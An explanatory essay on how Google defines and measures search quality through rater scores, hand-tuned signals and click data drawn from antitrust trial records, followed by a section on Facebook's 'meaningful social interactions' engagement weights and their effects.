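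Nayak found it hard to say what one point of IS means, but he said by way of comparison that removing Wikipedia from the index entirely would lower the score by about half a point. The drop is small because IS is an average over all kinds of queries, and for many of them Wikipedia is not the only good result. An average can also hide rare but severe failures. If a change took one query in 200 from a score of 80 to zero and left the rest alone, the overall score would fall by 80/200, or 0.4 points, which is less than the drop from removing Wikipedia.

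IS4@5, the version of the metric that came up at trial, scores the top five positions. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) gives the weights as 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. These fall faster than the NDCG discount, which gives the second result 63% of the weight of the first. The five positions include features such as answer boxes as well as ordinary links. If an answer box takes first place and ordinary links fill the other four, the links carry only 1.28 of the total 2.28, or 56%. A large improvement in how Google ranks web pages can therefore make a small difference to IS.

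Oard, an expert witness for the governments suing Google, quoted internal documents on what raters get wrong. Raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and sometimes undervalue fresh results because they don't know the events behind a query. In a 2021 document, Google told staff to treat the metric as "an approximation of user utility".

One slide in *Ranking for Research*, a Google talk for the company's own researchers that Oard's slides date to November 2018, lists 18 aspects of search quality. They include relevance, page quality, authority and freshness, as well as privacy, "social fairness", topical diversity and the health of the "web ecosystem". Below the list is the line "Capturing everything in a metric is tough!" A rater who grades one result at a time can't judge several of these aspects. A single page doesn't show, for example,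 whether the ranking as a whole deprives small publishers of visitors.

Google had some evidence that IS tracks more than raters' opinions. Nayak described experiments that linked changes in IS to how much people used search afterwards, which served as a proxy for helpfulness. People used search more when IS was higher, although they couldn't have known that anything had changed. The relationship was roughly linear over the range tested, but the analysts warned that it might not hold for larger changes. This is convergent validity in Jacobs and Wallach's sense, and it has the limit they point out, because usage is also a proxy. People may search more because they like the results or because they need several attempts to find anything.

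### Whether ratings affect rankings

Google's blog post says that ratings "don't directly impact" how a page appears in search. The company uses them to test planned changes, often by showing a rater the current results next to the new ones. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that John Mueller of Google said the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking".

The court record shows that Google also used raters' scores to tune and train parts of its ranking system. Oard quoted a table from Google's expert that lists the data behind several of these parts. Engineers set the parameters of Navboost, which counts clicks, to the values that gave the highest IS ratings. They fine-tuned two language-based models, RankBrain and DeepRank, on the ratings, and trained a third, RankEmbedBERT, on documents, queries, click logs and ratings. Nayak confirmed in testimony that the first three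 classes of these models used raters' scores as well as search logs.

In RankEmbed, a grade for one page can affect how other pages score. The model turns each query and each page into a list of numbers, called a vector, and scores the pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.8, 0.6), page A is (0.9, 0.4) and page B is (0.1, 1.0), then A scores 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 and B scores 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68. If raters prefer B, training adjusts the model so that B's vector moves closer to the query's. The same adjustment also moves the vectors of pages that resemble B, including pages that no rater has opened.

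The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies in the antitrust case, says RankEmbed was trained on part of 70 days of search logs and on raters' scores. It used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gave better results. At trial, Nayak said it was especially good for rare queries. But it can do badly on them, according to notes of his January 2025 call with Google's lawyers and expert witness, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as a court exhibit. Both can be true if the model handles rare queries better than earlier models did but still worse than it handles common ones.

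Google's public statement that raters' grades do not directly affect rankings is accurate if "directly" means that a Low grade does not push down the page that received it. But the grades help set the parameters that rank everyone's pages, so a site that no rater has graded can rise or fall because of what raters think of similar sites. The raters' scores will stay private. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors the click and query data behind RankEmbed, but the plaintiffs had conceded that the scores would not be included.

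Using the same kind of grade for training and testing creates the problem that Oard called "teaching to the test", an instance of Goodhart's law. Google measured its own results at about 3.9 IS points above those of Microsoft's Bing. Unlike Bing's models, Google's had been trained on grades from raters who follow Google's guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect that training rather than better results. The raters also saw every page as it would look on a phone, where Bing did worse. The objection is sound in principle, but Oard's slides give no corrected figure, so the evidence doesn't show how large the true gap is.

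Google has a reason to accept this risk. Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tend to make the results of live experiments look slightly worse, because people click on trashy headlines. A system tuned only on clicks would therefore undo those improvements.

### The quality score Q*

Google needs a quality score for billions of pages, and raters see only a tiny sample of them, so it uses a score called Q* (pronounced "Q star") for ranking. In a February 2025 call with Google's lawyers and expert witness, the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim equated Q* with trustworthiness, according to notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice. The score depends largely on the site and is mostly *static*, meaning that a page has the same score whatever the query. But if a searcher seems to want something narrow and technical, Google may prefer a technical site to a good general one.

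The remedies opinion found that the quality measures come largely from sources other than user data. It also cites a question, not testimony, from a plaintiffs' lawyer, who asked a witness whether he understood that most of the quality signal comes "from the webpage itself". That seems to conflict with Kim's remark about the site. Perhaps the inputs are mostly things a program can read from a page, which Google then pools across a site. Google has not published the formula, and the sentence in which Kim says what Q* is about is blacked out in the public exhibits.

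A site-level score lets Google judge a new article before it has any links. If the article appears on a site with a good record, it can rank well within minutes. But the score puts good pages on obscure sites at a disadvantage and gives careless pages on famous sites a reputation they didn't earn. The score also matters before ranking. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quality signals help Google decide how often to revisit a page, so a low score can also delay improvements from showing up in the index.

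The plaintiffs wanted Google to share its quality measures with competitors. The court refused because those measures are mainly the product of engineering, but it did order Google to share its spam scores.

### Curves, thresholds and logarithms

Kim said that engineers craft almost every signal by hand. They look at the data, choose a curve such as a sigmoid, and decide where its threshold should be. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

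S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The value is 0.5 at the midpoint m, and k sets how steep the curve is there. As an invented example, let x be the percentage of a page's text that is original, with m = 50 and k = 0.1.

| Original text | Value with midpoint 50 | Value with midpoint 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With the midpoint at 50, a publisher who raises a page's original text from 40% to 60% gains 0.46, while one who raises it from 80% to 100% gains only 0.04. Moving the midpoint to 70 cuts the value of a page with 60% original text from 0.73 to 0.27. Kim said that in the extreme case, someone at Google picks the midpoint manually. For most signals, a regression fits the curve to data that can include page content, clicks and raters' labels, so the ratings also affect the ranking at this stage.

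The notes of Nayak's call describe how the signals combine. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

score = w₁ · log(x₁) + w₂ · log(x₂) + …

If a raw signal x doubles, its term rises from w · log(x) to w · log(2x), a gain of w · log(2) whatever the starting value. Going from 10 linking sites to 20 therefore adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Without the logarithm, the second jump would add a thousand times as much as the first, and the biggest sites' raw numbers would outweigh every other signal.

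Because each doubling of links brings the same gain, cheating is easiest for small sites and gets harder as a site grows. A site with 10 links needs only 10 fake ones for its first doubling, but each further doubling takes twice as many as the one before. Getting from 10 links to 10,240 takes ten doublings, and the last requires 5,120 new links.

Adding weighted logarithms is also equivalent to multiplying the raw signals, each raised to the power of its weight. High scores on other signals therefore can't easily make up for a score near zero on one. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so engineers who use such formulas often add 1 to each count first, which makes the doubling rule only approximate for small numbers. The notes don't show whether Google does this, or how the logarithms relate to Kim's sigmoids. The two may apply at different levels of the system.

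Google accepts this manual work so that its engineers can find the fault when a result goes wrong. Nayak called this a philosophical position that held for his first decade at the company. Since 2015 Google has relied much more on machine learning, but it feeds the outputs of the large models into the older structure as extra signals rather than letting them rank pages alone. Google's engineers can easily inspect a hand-set threshold, but outsiders can't see the threshold or the reason for it.

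### Content farms and Panda

Kim started Google's page quality team around 2008, when content farms, which published articles in order to show advertisements, were becoming a serious problem. These companies paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands on each topic. Every article contained the words people searched for, and the sites were large enough to collect links, so they did well on Google's two oldest kinds of signal.

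Google's best-known response was Panda, a classifier it launched in February 2011. Two Google engineers explained how it worked to Steven Levy in a *Wired* interview that March. Google showed sites to outside testers and asked whether they would give each site their credit card details, or trust it about medicine for their children. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites testers trusted from the ones they didn't. This operationalized "quality" as the answers to a set of questions. Those answers served as labels, and the classifier applied the pattern to sites that no tester had seen.

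Google said that its Panda update noticeably changed the results of about 12% of searches in the United States. Panda evaluated whole sites more than single articles, and Google warned publishers that weak pages in one section could lower the rankings of good pages elsewhere on the site. Writers whose good articles ranked lower for this reason could not appeal and could only move to another site.

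Panda made 50-cent articles a worse investment, but the problem came back once articles became almost free. In the 2025 notes, Kim says that people still complain about quality and that AI is making it worse.

### The Holocaust query

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Observer* that the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page arguing that it did not, from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Deniers write pages asking whether the Holocaust happened and historians usually don't, so the page matched the words of the query unusually closely without any signal obviously malfunctioning.

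Google changed its systems so that reliable sources come first, according to the notes of Nayak's call that the U.S. Department of Justice published. In 2017 it also changed its definition of a good result by adding more examples of misleading pages, hoaxes and unexpected offensive results to the rater guidelines. Raters who followed the new text would give such pages lower grades, which would lower the IS score and give engineers a measured fault to fix. According to Kim's notes, engineers can also respond more quickly by adjusting how a signal treats unusual cases after something has attracted press attention.

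A reporter noticed this problem, which would have been hard to find by watching the average score. Google estimated in April 2017 that about 0.25% of daily queries returned offensive or clearly misleading content. If all those queries fell from 80 IS points to zero, the overall score would drop by 0.2, less than half the drop from losing Wikipedia.

Nayak also used the case to explain why variety is hard to score. Someone who searches for "Michael Jordan" may want the basketball player or another person with that name, so a good first page covers more than one. Applying the same preference for variety to a search about the Holocaust would put denial on the first page. An engineer can only tell the two searches apart by deciding that the first is ambiguous and the second has an answer.

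### Invented experts and review spam

After Google said it valued experience and expertise, some publishers invented authors who appeared to have them. In November 2023, *Futurism* reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist. One, "Drew Ortiz", had a biography about a life spent outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a site of AI-generated faces. The publisher blamed an outside supplier and said the supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

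No public evidence shows that Google's systems rewarded these invented author profiles, and the company has said that an author's name on a page is not a ranking factor. The publishers may have been following the manual for Google's human raters rather than anything the algorithm measures. A made-up biography can still fool both raters and readers. Under the guidelines, raters should now give the Lowest grade to pages that use invented authors to make machine-written text look like the work of people. But raters have to spot the fake first, and a stolen photograph is easier to detect than a plausible written biography.

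Product reviews were a lucrative target for search spam because sites earn a commission when readers click through and buy something. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized for search engines, carry more commission links and show signs of simpler, more repetitive writing. Google's updates reduced spam, but often only temporarily. The study covers only product reviews in 2022 and 2023, and its measures of text quality are also proxies. Google objected to the narrow sample and pointed out that it had done better than its competitors.

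Google's big spam update came after that data. In April 2024, the company said that changes launched the previous month had cut "low-quality, unoriginal content" in its results by 45%. Google used its own definition of low quality and published no method for reproducing the figure. Kim's complaint about AI, ten months later, suggests that engineers did not think the problem was solved.

### Whether a quality criterion can be neutral

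Regulators have started to ask what Google may count as quality. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and gave it six months to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case about Google's policy on *site reputation abuse*, which means publishing an outsider's pages on a respected site so that they rank better. The policy typically targets newspapers that host coupon pages made by commercial partners. The Commission suspects that it demotes news publishers for a legitimate way of making money, and said it aimed to finish the case within 12 months.

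In *Algorithmic Neutrality* (2023), the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown uses search engines to test the idea behind such rules. Phillips-Brown considers a search engine neutral only if values such as political ideology or its owner's financial interests play no part in the ranking, and argues that no search engine can meet this standard.

An older argument from the philosophy of science helps to show why. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Google's thresholds raise the same issue. Suppose a classifier estimates a probability p that a page is unreliable. Showing a bad page does harm B, and hiding a good one does harm G. Demoting the page makes sense when

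p · B > (1 − p) · G, that is, when p > G / (B + G)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If showing bad medical advice is nine times as harmful as hiding a good page, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a page that is probably fine can be moved down the list. If hiding a small publisher's honest work is four times as harmful as showing a poor recipe, the threshold rises to 0.8. Data about web pages can't supply B and G, so somebody has to decide how much each harm matters.

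A search engine can't use philosophers' standard reply to Rudner, which is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do with it. The engine has to rank one page above another, and if it combines the probability with relevance or freshness, it needs a weight for each.

Phillips-Brown distinguishes two kinds of bias, so the British requirement can still be met, and complaints about bias can still have a point, even if every ranking is biased. A search engine can fail at its own aim, for instance by ranking a less relevant page higher when it aims for relevance. It can also let other values affect the ranking, such as its owner's profits. A regulator can look for both without pretending that the aim itself is value-free. "Objective" then means only that Google states its criteria, applies them to its own services as it does to everyone else's, and can show why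 a page moved.

Google says it already does this. In an internal talk, it warned researchers never to ask in writing why a Google product ranked too low or how to lower a particular site's ranking, adding "We do not do such things." It also told them to keep the workings of search secret, because manipulation was constant and well funded. This is a problem for any transparency rule, since spammers could use a published threshold to work out exactly how much effort they need. Nayak responded to the European case by saying that the investigation was misguided, that the policy protects people from spam, and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

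Google is right that a newspaper's reporting is weak evidence of the quality of a coupon list that another company wrote. But the list could benefit from the newspaper's reputation only because Google chose to score quality largely by site, and the policy puts the burden of correcting for that choice on publishers. The Commission can check whether Google treats a newspaper's partners the same way it treats its own partners. It is harder to decide how much of the newspaper's score the coupon page deserves, because that depends on what Google meant the score to reward.

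## How Google uses clicks as evidence of a good result

Google's raters have only a few minutes to grasp a topic, while searchers may have years of experience with it, according to an internal presentation shown at the antitrust trial. Searchers also reveal something about what they think by clicking on some results and skipping others.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7* (2023), Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google for over 17 years, explained why clicks are useful evidence. A person can tell whether a page is relevant by reading it. Computers couldn't read, so Google showed pages to people and recorded their reactions. Lehman called this "sort of a trick" that gives a hint of whether a page is relevant. According to Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits*, the reactions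 Google counts include clicks, attention on a result, swipes and entering a new query.

### The Navboost table

Google stores clicks in a system called Navboost. Notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice describe it as a lookup table with counts of user activity for each pair of query and page. Google can look up the pages people chose for a query or the queries that led people to a page.

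Nayak described Navboost under oath in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). It dates from about 2005 or earlier and covers clicks for all queries from the past 13 months, down from 18 months until 2017. Nayak said that older clicks can be worth more than fresh ones for some queries, such as those for turkey recipes. A 13-month window always includes the previous Thanksgiving.

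Google first uses its index to find tens of thousands of pages that match the query. Navboost then helps cut these to several hundred, along with PageRank and signals for topic and location, and machine-learning models adjust the scores of the best candidates. Nayak said Navboost was "by no means the only factor", partly because many pages have no clicks. Other signals must get a new page into the results before searchers can click on it.

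Click counts can lump together people who want different things. In 2014, a Google newsletter discussed the query "norton pub". People on desktop computers meant a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. The first and third most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was no use to someone in California. Navboost therefore keeps separate data for different devices and places, which leaves fewer clicks to learn from in each group.

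A related system called Glue covers the other features on the results page, such as maps and pictures. One version uses only the last 24 hours of data and runs about ten minutes behind, according to a document Oard quoted. On most days, someone who types "nice pictures" probably wants attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, most people who typed it wanted news from the city. The fast version of Glue could then remove the usual block of pictures.

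### What a click can mean

People choose a search result by its title and a line or two of text, before seeing the page. A click therefore shows only that the result looked promising, which is why clickbait works.

The usual remedy is *dwell time*, which is how long a person stays on a page before going back to the results. Kim said in his 2025 call with Google's lawyers that this was historically Google's basic click signal, according to notes from the U.S. Department of Justice.

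But a satisfied reader may return quickly, as in the news-app example, and a frustrated one may spend four minutes searching a company's website for a refund form before concluding that it isn't there. People who never return may have found what they wanted or given up.

A good result can also get no click. If the results page shows today's exchange rate, a person who wanted the rate can read it and leave. The click log then looks the same as if every result had been useless. Glue also records hovers and time spent on the results page, which may help tell the two cases apart, but a long pause could mean careful reading or confusion.

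### Correcting for position

Even a perfectly honest title gets few clicks if nobody sees it. The *examination model* is a simple description of position bias:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(judged relevant)

P(seen), the chance that a searcher sees a result, depends on the result's position. P(judged relevant) is the chance that someone who sees the result thinks it is worth opening. Suppose that in 100 searches, everyone sees result 1 and 30 people click on it, while only half see result 2 and 20 click on it. Result 1 gets more clicks, but the estimates of P(judged relevant) are 30/100 = 0.30 for result 1 and 20/50 = 0.40 for result 2, so result 2 should move up.

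An early Google signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it, but a link's position also affects its clicks. The notes of Nayak's call use the query "currency conversion" as an example. The first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it gets more clicks because it is first, and a system that ranks by those clicks will keep it there. A Google engineer later built a version of the signal that accounts for position. The public notes don't give its formula.

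In 2017, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel published a general method called *inverse-propensity weighting* in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. It counts each click as 1/p clicks, where p is the chance that the searcher saw the result. In the example, a click on result 1 counts once and a click on result 2 counts twice. If r is the chance that someone who sees a result judges it relevant, a click occurs with probability p · r and counts as 1/p. The average count per search is therefore p · r · (1/p) = r, which doesn't depend on the result's position.

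It cancels out only on average, and small samples can be far from the average. If we treat the two sets of clicks as independent, the gap of 0.10 between the two results has a standard error of about 0.09 with 100 searches, so chance could easily explain it. With 10,000 searches the standard error is about 0.009, and the gap is convincing. The problem is worse further down the page. If only 2% of people see a result, each click on it counts as 50, and one accidental tap can change its score a lot.

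The method also needs the right value of p. If 70% of people saw result 2, rather than 50%, its estimate would be 20/70, or 0.29, and the original order would be correct. One way to find p is to swap results at random, which shows some searchers a slightly worse order, and compare how many clicks the same page gets in different positions.

### Trust in the top result

A Cornell University experiment that Joachims and colleagues published in 2005 suggests that people click on the top result partly because they trust the search engine. Students used Google to answer questions. With the results in their normal order, they clicked on the first one 42% of the time and the second 8% of the time. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, students clicked on the new first result 34% of the time and the new second result 12% of the time.

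A page that Google had ranked second got about four times as many clicks when it moved up one place. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, so they hadn't simply overlooked the second. The clicks still contained some information about the pages. Averaged over both positions, Google's original first choice got 27% and its second choice 21%, a much smaller difference than the 42% and 8% they got in the original order.

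This is a problem for the examination model because the chance that people judge a page relevant also depends on its position. If engineers estimated p from eye movements, they would treat the top two positions as nearly equal and leave most of the bias in place. Random swaps work better because they measure the whole effect of position, including trust. In the Cornell experiment, moving from first place to second cut clicks to 29% of their previous level for one page and 24% for the other, so a single correction would have suited both fairly well. But the sample was small, and students using Google in the early 2000s may not behave like people searching on phones today.

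*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on a social feed. The researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's page of popular posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and the researchers rotated their order so that each post appeared in every position across the screenshots. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they wanted to read. They then rated six of the ten, including some they hadn't chosen, for relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

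The first position received 13.3% of all choices and the ninth 8.2%. Each would have received 10% if position made no difference. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. Only 27 people, or 4.6%, said that position had influenced them. Ratings didn't change measurably with position, so the order seems to have affected which posts people chose but not what they thought of them. The effect could well be larger in a real feed, since the experiment asked people to consider only ten posts and many users would never scroll that far.

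Chan and colleagues also asked participants why they had skipped a particular post. Of the 84 people who wrote their own explanation, 24 were tired of politics, 11 had learned everything they needed without opening the post, and 8 had seen it before. A system that treats every skip as a sign of poor quality would count all of these against the post.

The corrections for position don't account for what people find attractive. Suppose 40% of the people who see a link to a page about a miracle cure open it, while 30% open a link to a hospital's page on the same disease. Inverse-propensity weighting would recover both rates and put the miracle cure first. Dwell time might not help either, because someone who believes a false article may read it to the end.

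### Testing changes on live traffic

Google also uses clicks to decide whether to launch a change to its rankings. Nayak described experiments that *interleave* results, mixing the lists from the old and new systems into one. Searchers see only the mixed list, and their clicks show which system's results they prefer. In a common version of this design, a coin toss decides which system places the first result, so neither always gets the advantage of the top position.

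Such tests need many searches. If the new system wins 51% of the comparisons, it takes about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish that result from chance. In its 2018 talk for researchers, Google listed this among the "known shortcomings" of live tests, called the link between behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous", and warned that individual examples are difficult to interpret. A large sample averages out random noise but not a consistent preference for trashy headlines, so Google also has raters check changes.

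Before Google shortened Navboost's click history in 2017, it ran a live test and had raters compare results side by side. Raters can miss things that searchers know, such as which Norton they meant, and searchers can reward results that raters would mark down. A change that does well with both groups is therefore safer than one that does well with only one of them.

### Google's doubts and the court's finding

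Nayak said in his 2025 call that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and a "poor proxy" for improving people's experience. Manipulation would be cheapest for rare queries. Suppose a query gets 20 searches a month, or 260 in Navboost's 13 months, and 26 of those searches end in a click on a certain page. If the page's owner pays for 50 more searches that each end in a click on it, its click rate rises from 10% to about 25%. The same 50 clicks would not noticeably change a page's click rate for a query with a million searches a month. Google presumably filters out some fake clicks, but for a rare query the filter has few real clicks to compare them with.

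The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that user data is "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. Google uses it to decide which sites to visit and how often, to organize its index, to rank pages and to test new features. According to an internal document quoted by the court, each search brings back "crystal-clear user feedback" about which result is better, and learning from this feedback was perhaps the main way web ranking had improved for 15 years.

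Google had reasons to play down clicks. The plaintiffs wanted it to share its click data, and the court's data-sharing order covered the data behind Glue, which includes Navboost's. In the 2018 talk, Google told staff to discuss clicks only with people who knew to keep quiet, and called its public position "debatable". Lehman thought the secrecy was pointless because "pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*). But Google described the link between behaviour and quality as tenuous two years before the government sued, so it did not invent that doubt for the trial.

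The two positions are compatible because a weak signal can still be a useful input. Google sets Navboost's parameters by raters' scores rather than training its whole system to maximize clicks, so if clicks pointed to pages that raters disliked, engineers would have a reason to give them less influence. Clicks are also better evidence of intent than of accuracy. The court called user data "a strong proxy for users' intent", and millions of clicks can show that people who type "norton pub" on a phone want a pub, but they can't show whether a page about a disease is accurate.

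The value of all this data is harder to determine. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, relied on an experiment in which Google retrained six ranking components with less user data. The results differed by 0.113 points on the raters' scale, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing was 3.9 points. On these figures, the amount of user data explains about 3% of the gap, and possibly none of it.

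Oard objected that Google had retrained only some of the components that use such data, and that a frozen copy of the system can't show the benefit of fresh clicks. He also found a substantial effect on rare queries, which an overall average can hide. The most basic problem is that raters scored the results. If clicks are valuable because they reveal things searchers want that raters can't guess, the experiment will miss some of that value.

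## How Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions"

Clicks show what people want to open, but people can spend an evening opening things and feel worse afterward. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed, the stream of posts on each user's home screen, to encourage "meaningful" interactions. Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

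Ortutay (2018) reported in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* that Facebook gave few details about how it would define "meaningful". The definition became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents.

### The research on well-being

A month before the announcement, two Facebook employees set out the research behind it in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as writing to friends. In a University of Michigan experiment with 84 students, those who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those who posted or talked to friends. Another study found worse mental health among people who clicked on about four times as many links as the average person, or liked twice as many posts.

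Facebook had also run a study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. People who sent or received more messages and comments reported feeling less lonely, less depressed and better supported, especially when they talked with close friends. Broadcasting status updates did not have this effect.

This is reasonable evidence that talking to friends is better than scrolling, though much of it is correlational, and people who feel well may write to their friends more. It gives no reason to think that arguing with strangers under a news story is good for anyone. It also suggests that a like is a poor sign of well-being.

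Facebook had a second reason to want more comments. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from the leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Personal posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Facebook would count more comments as success whether they made people happier or only kept them active on the site, so it couldn't tell from the number of comments which of its two aims it was meeting.

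### Points for each interaction

Facebook called its metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Engineers assigned points to each kind of interaction. Metz took the point values in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* from an internal December 2017 note.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
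| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for likes, reactions and comments, but 30 for an RSVP to an event. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 if their only connection was belonging to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

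Suppose post A gets 100 likes and 2 significant comments, while post B gets 20 likes and 10 significant comments, all from friends. A scores 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 points and B scores 20 + 10 × 30 = 320, twice as many. If a comment were worth 5 points, A would win by 110 to 70. The multipliers for who comments can also change the order. If B's comments come from strangers, they are worth 9 points each, and B falls behind A with 110. If they come from members of the same group, B stays just ahead with 170.

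B would also have 320 points if all ten comments were insults, because the formula doesn't account for what a comment says. "I hope you lose your job" earns the same 30 points as "I hope you get the job", while "congratulations!" is too short to count as significant.

These points measure interactions that have already happened, and Facebook used them to judge whether a change to the feed succeeded. To rank a post before anyone has replied to it, the system uses a weighted sum of predicted interactions.

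### How Facebook chose the weights

Facebook's engineers had just over a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

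Engineers also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflect, at least in part, how much an interaction leads people to keep posting. Someone who posts again because of a comment may have been pleased by it or may want to answer back.

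Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, told Metz that the surveys looked limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The surveys' most useful finding was that relationships matter, and the formula reflected this through its multipliers. But even with the lower multiplier for strangers, a stranger's five-word comment counted as much as nine likes from a friend.

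A Facebook friendship is also weaker evidence that two people are close than it seems. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to be friends. The feed rarely shows people posts from friends who don't share their interests, so they have little reason to decline a friend request. They end up with "friends" they hardly know, and the formula can treat a comment from one of them as an exchange between friends. Other employees disagreed in the comments on the presentation.

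### Predicted reshares

One part of the ranking, called *downstream MSI*, gave a post extra points if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it again after the first reshare. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of writing a significant comment on a post, which is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. They also have a 2% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would draw four significant comments from their friends. That adds 0.02 × 4 × 30 = 2.4 points. Most of the post's score then comes from how other people might react to it, so the reader may see it mainly because they could reshare it.

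Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of *deep reshares*, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

### What publishers and parties did

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

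That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern in their own data. A memo from November 2018 reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains.

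Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

The parties' accounts are weaker evidence than the quotations make them seem. A party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame an algorithm, and nobody has compared these parties with similar ones that the ranking change did not affect. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. The complaints are more persuasive together because publishers and parties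 in several countries described the same incentive, which follows directly from a formula that gives a comment 30 points regardless of its tone.

### The weight of an angry face

Facebook also gave points for angry reactions. In 2016 it had added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that from 2017 each of these counted five times as much as a like. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort and so suggests a stronger feeling. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted to express dislike to use the angry face, which would have led Facebook to show more posts of the same kind.

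Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that this account implies that Facebook singled out anger, when all the new reactions got the same weight. The correction is fair, but the equal weighting caused the problem. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. Haha and wow reactions had the same tendency. Some reactions also meant different things in different countries. In Myanmar, according to an internal note that Metz quotes, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

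Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised the weight of love to 2. Staff had proposed different weights for different reactions in 2019, but the company didn't adopt them then because it didn't want to pass judgment on emotions. Equal weights were also a judgment, since they made an angry reaction count as much as a love reaction.

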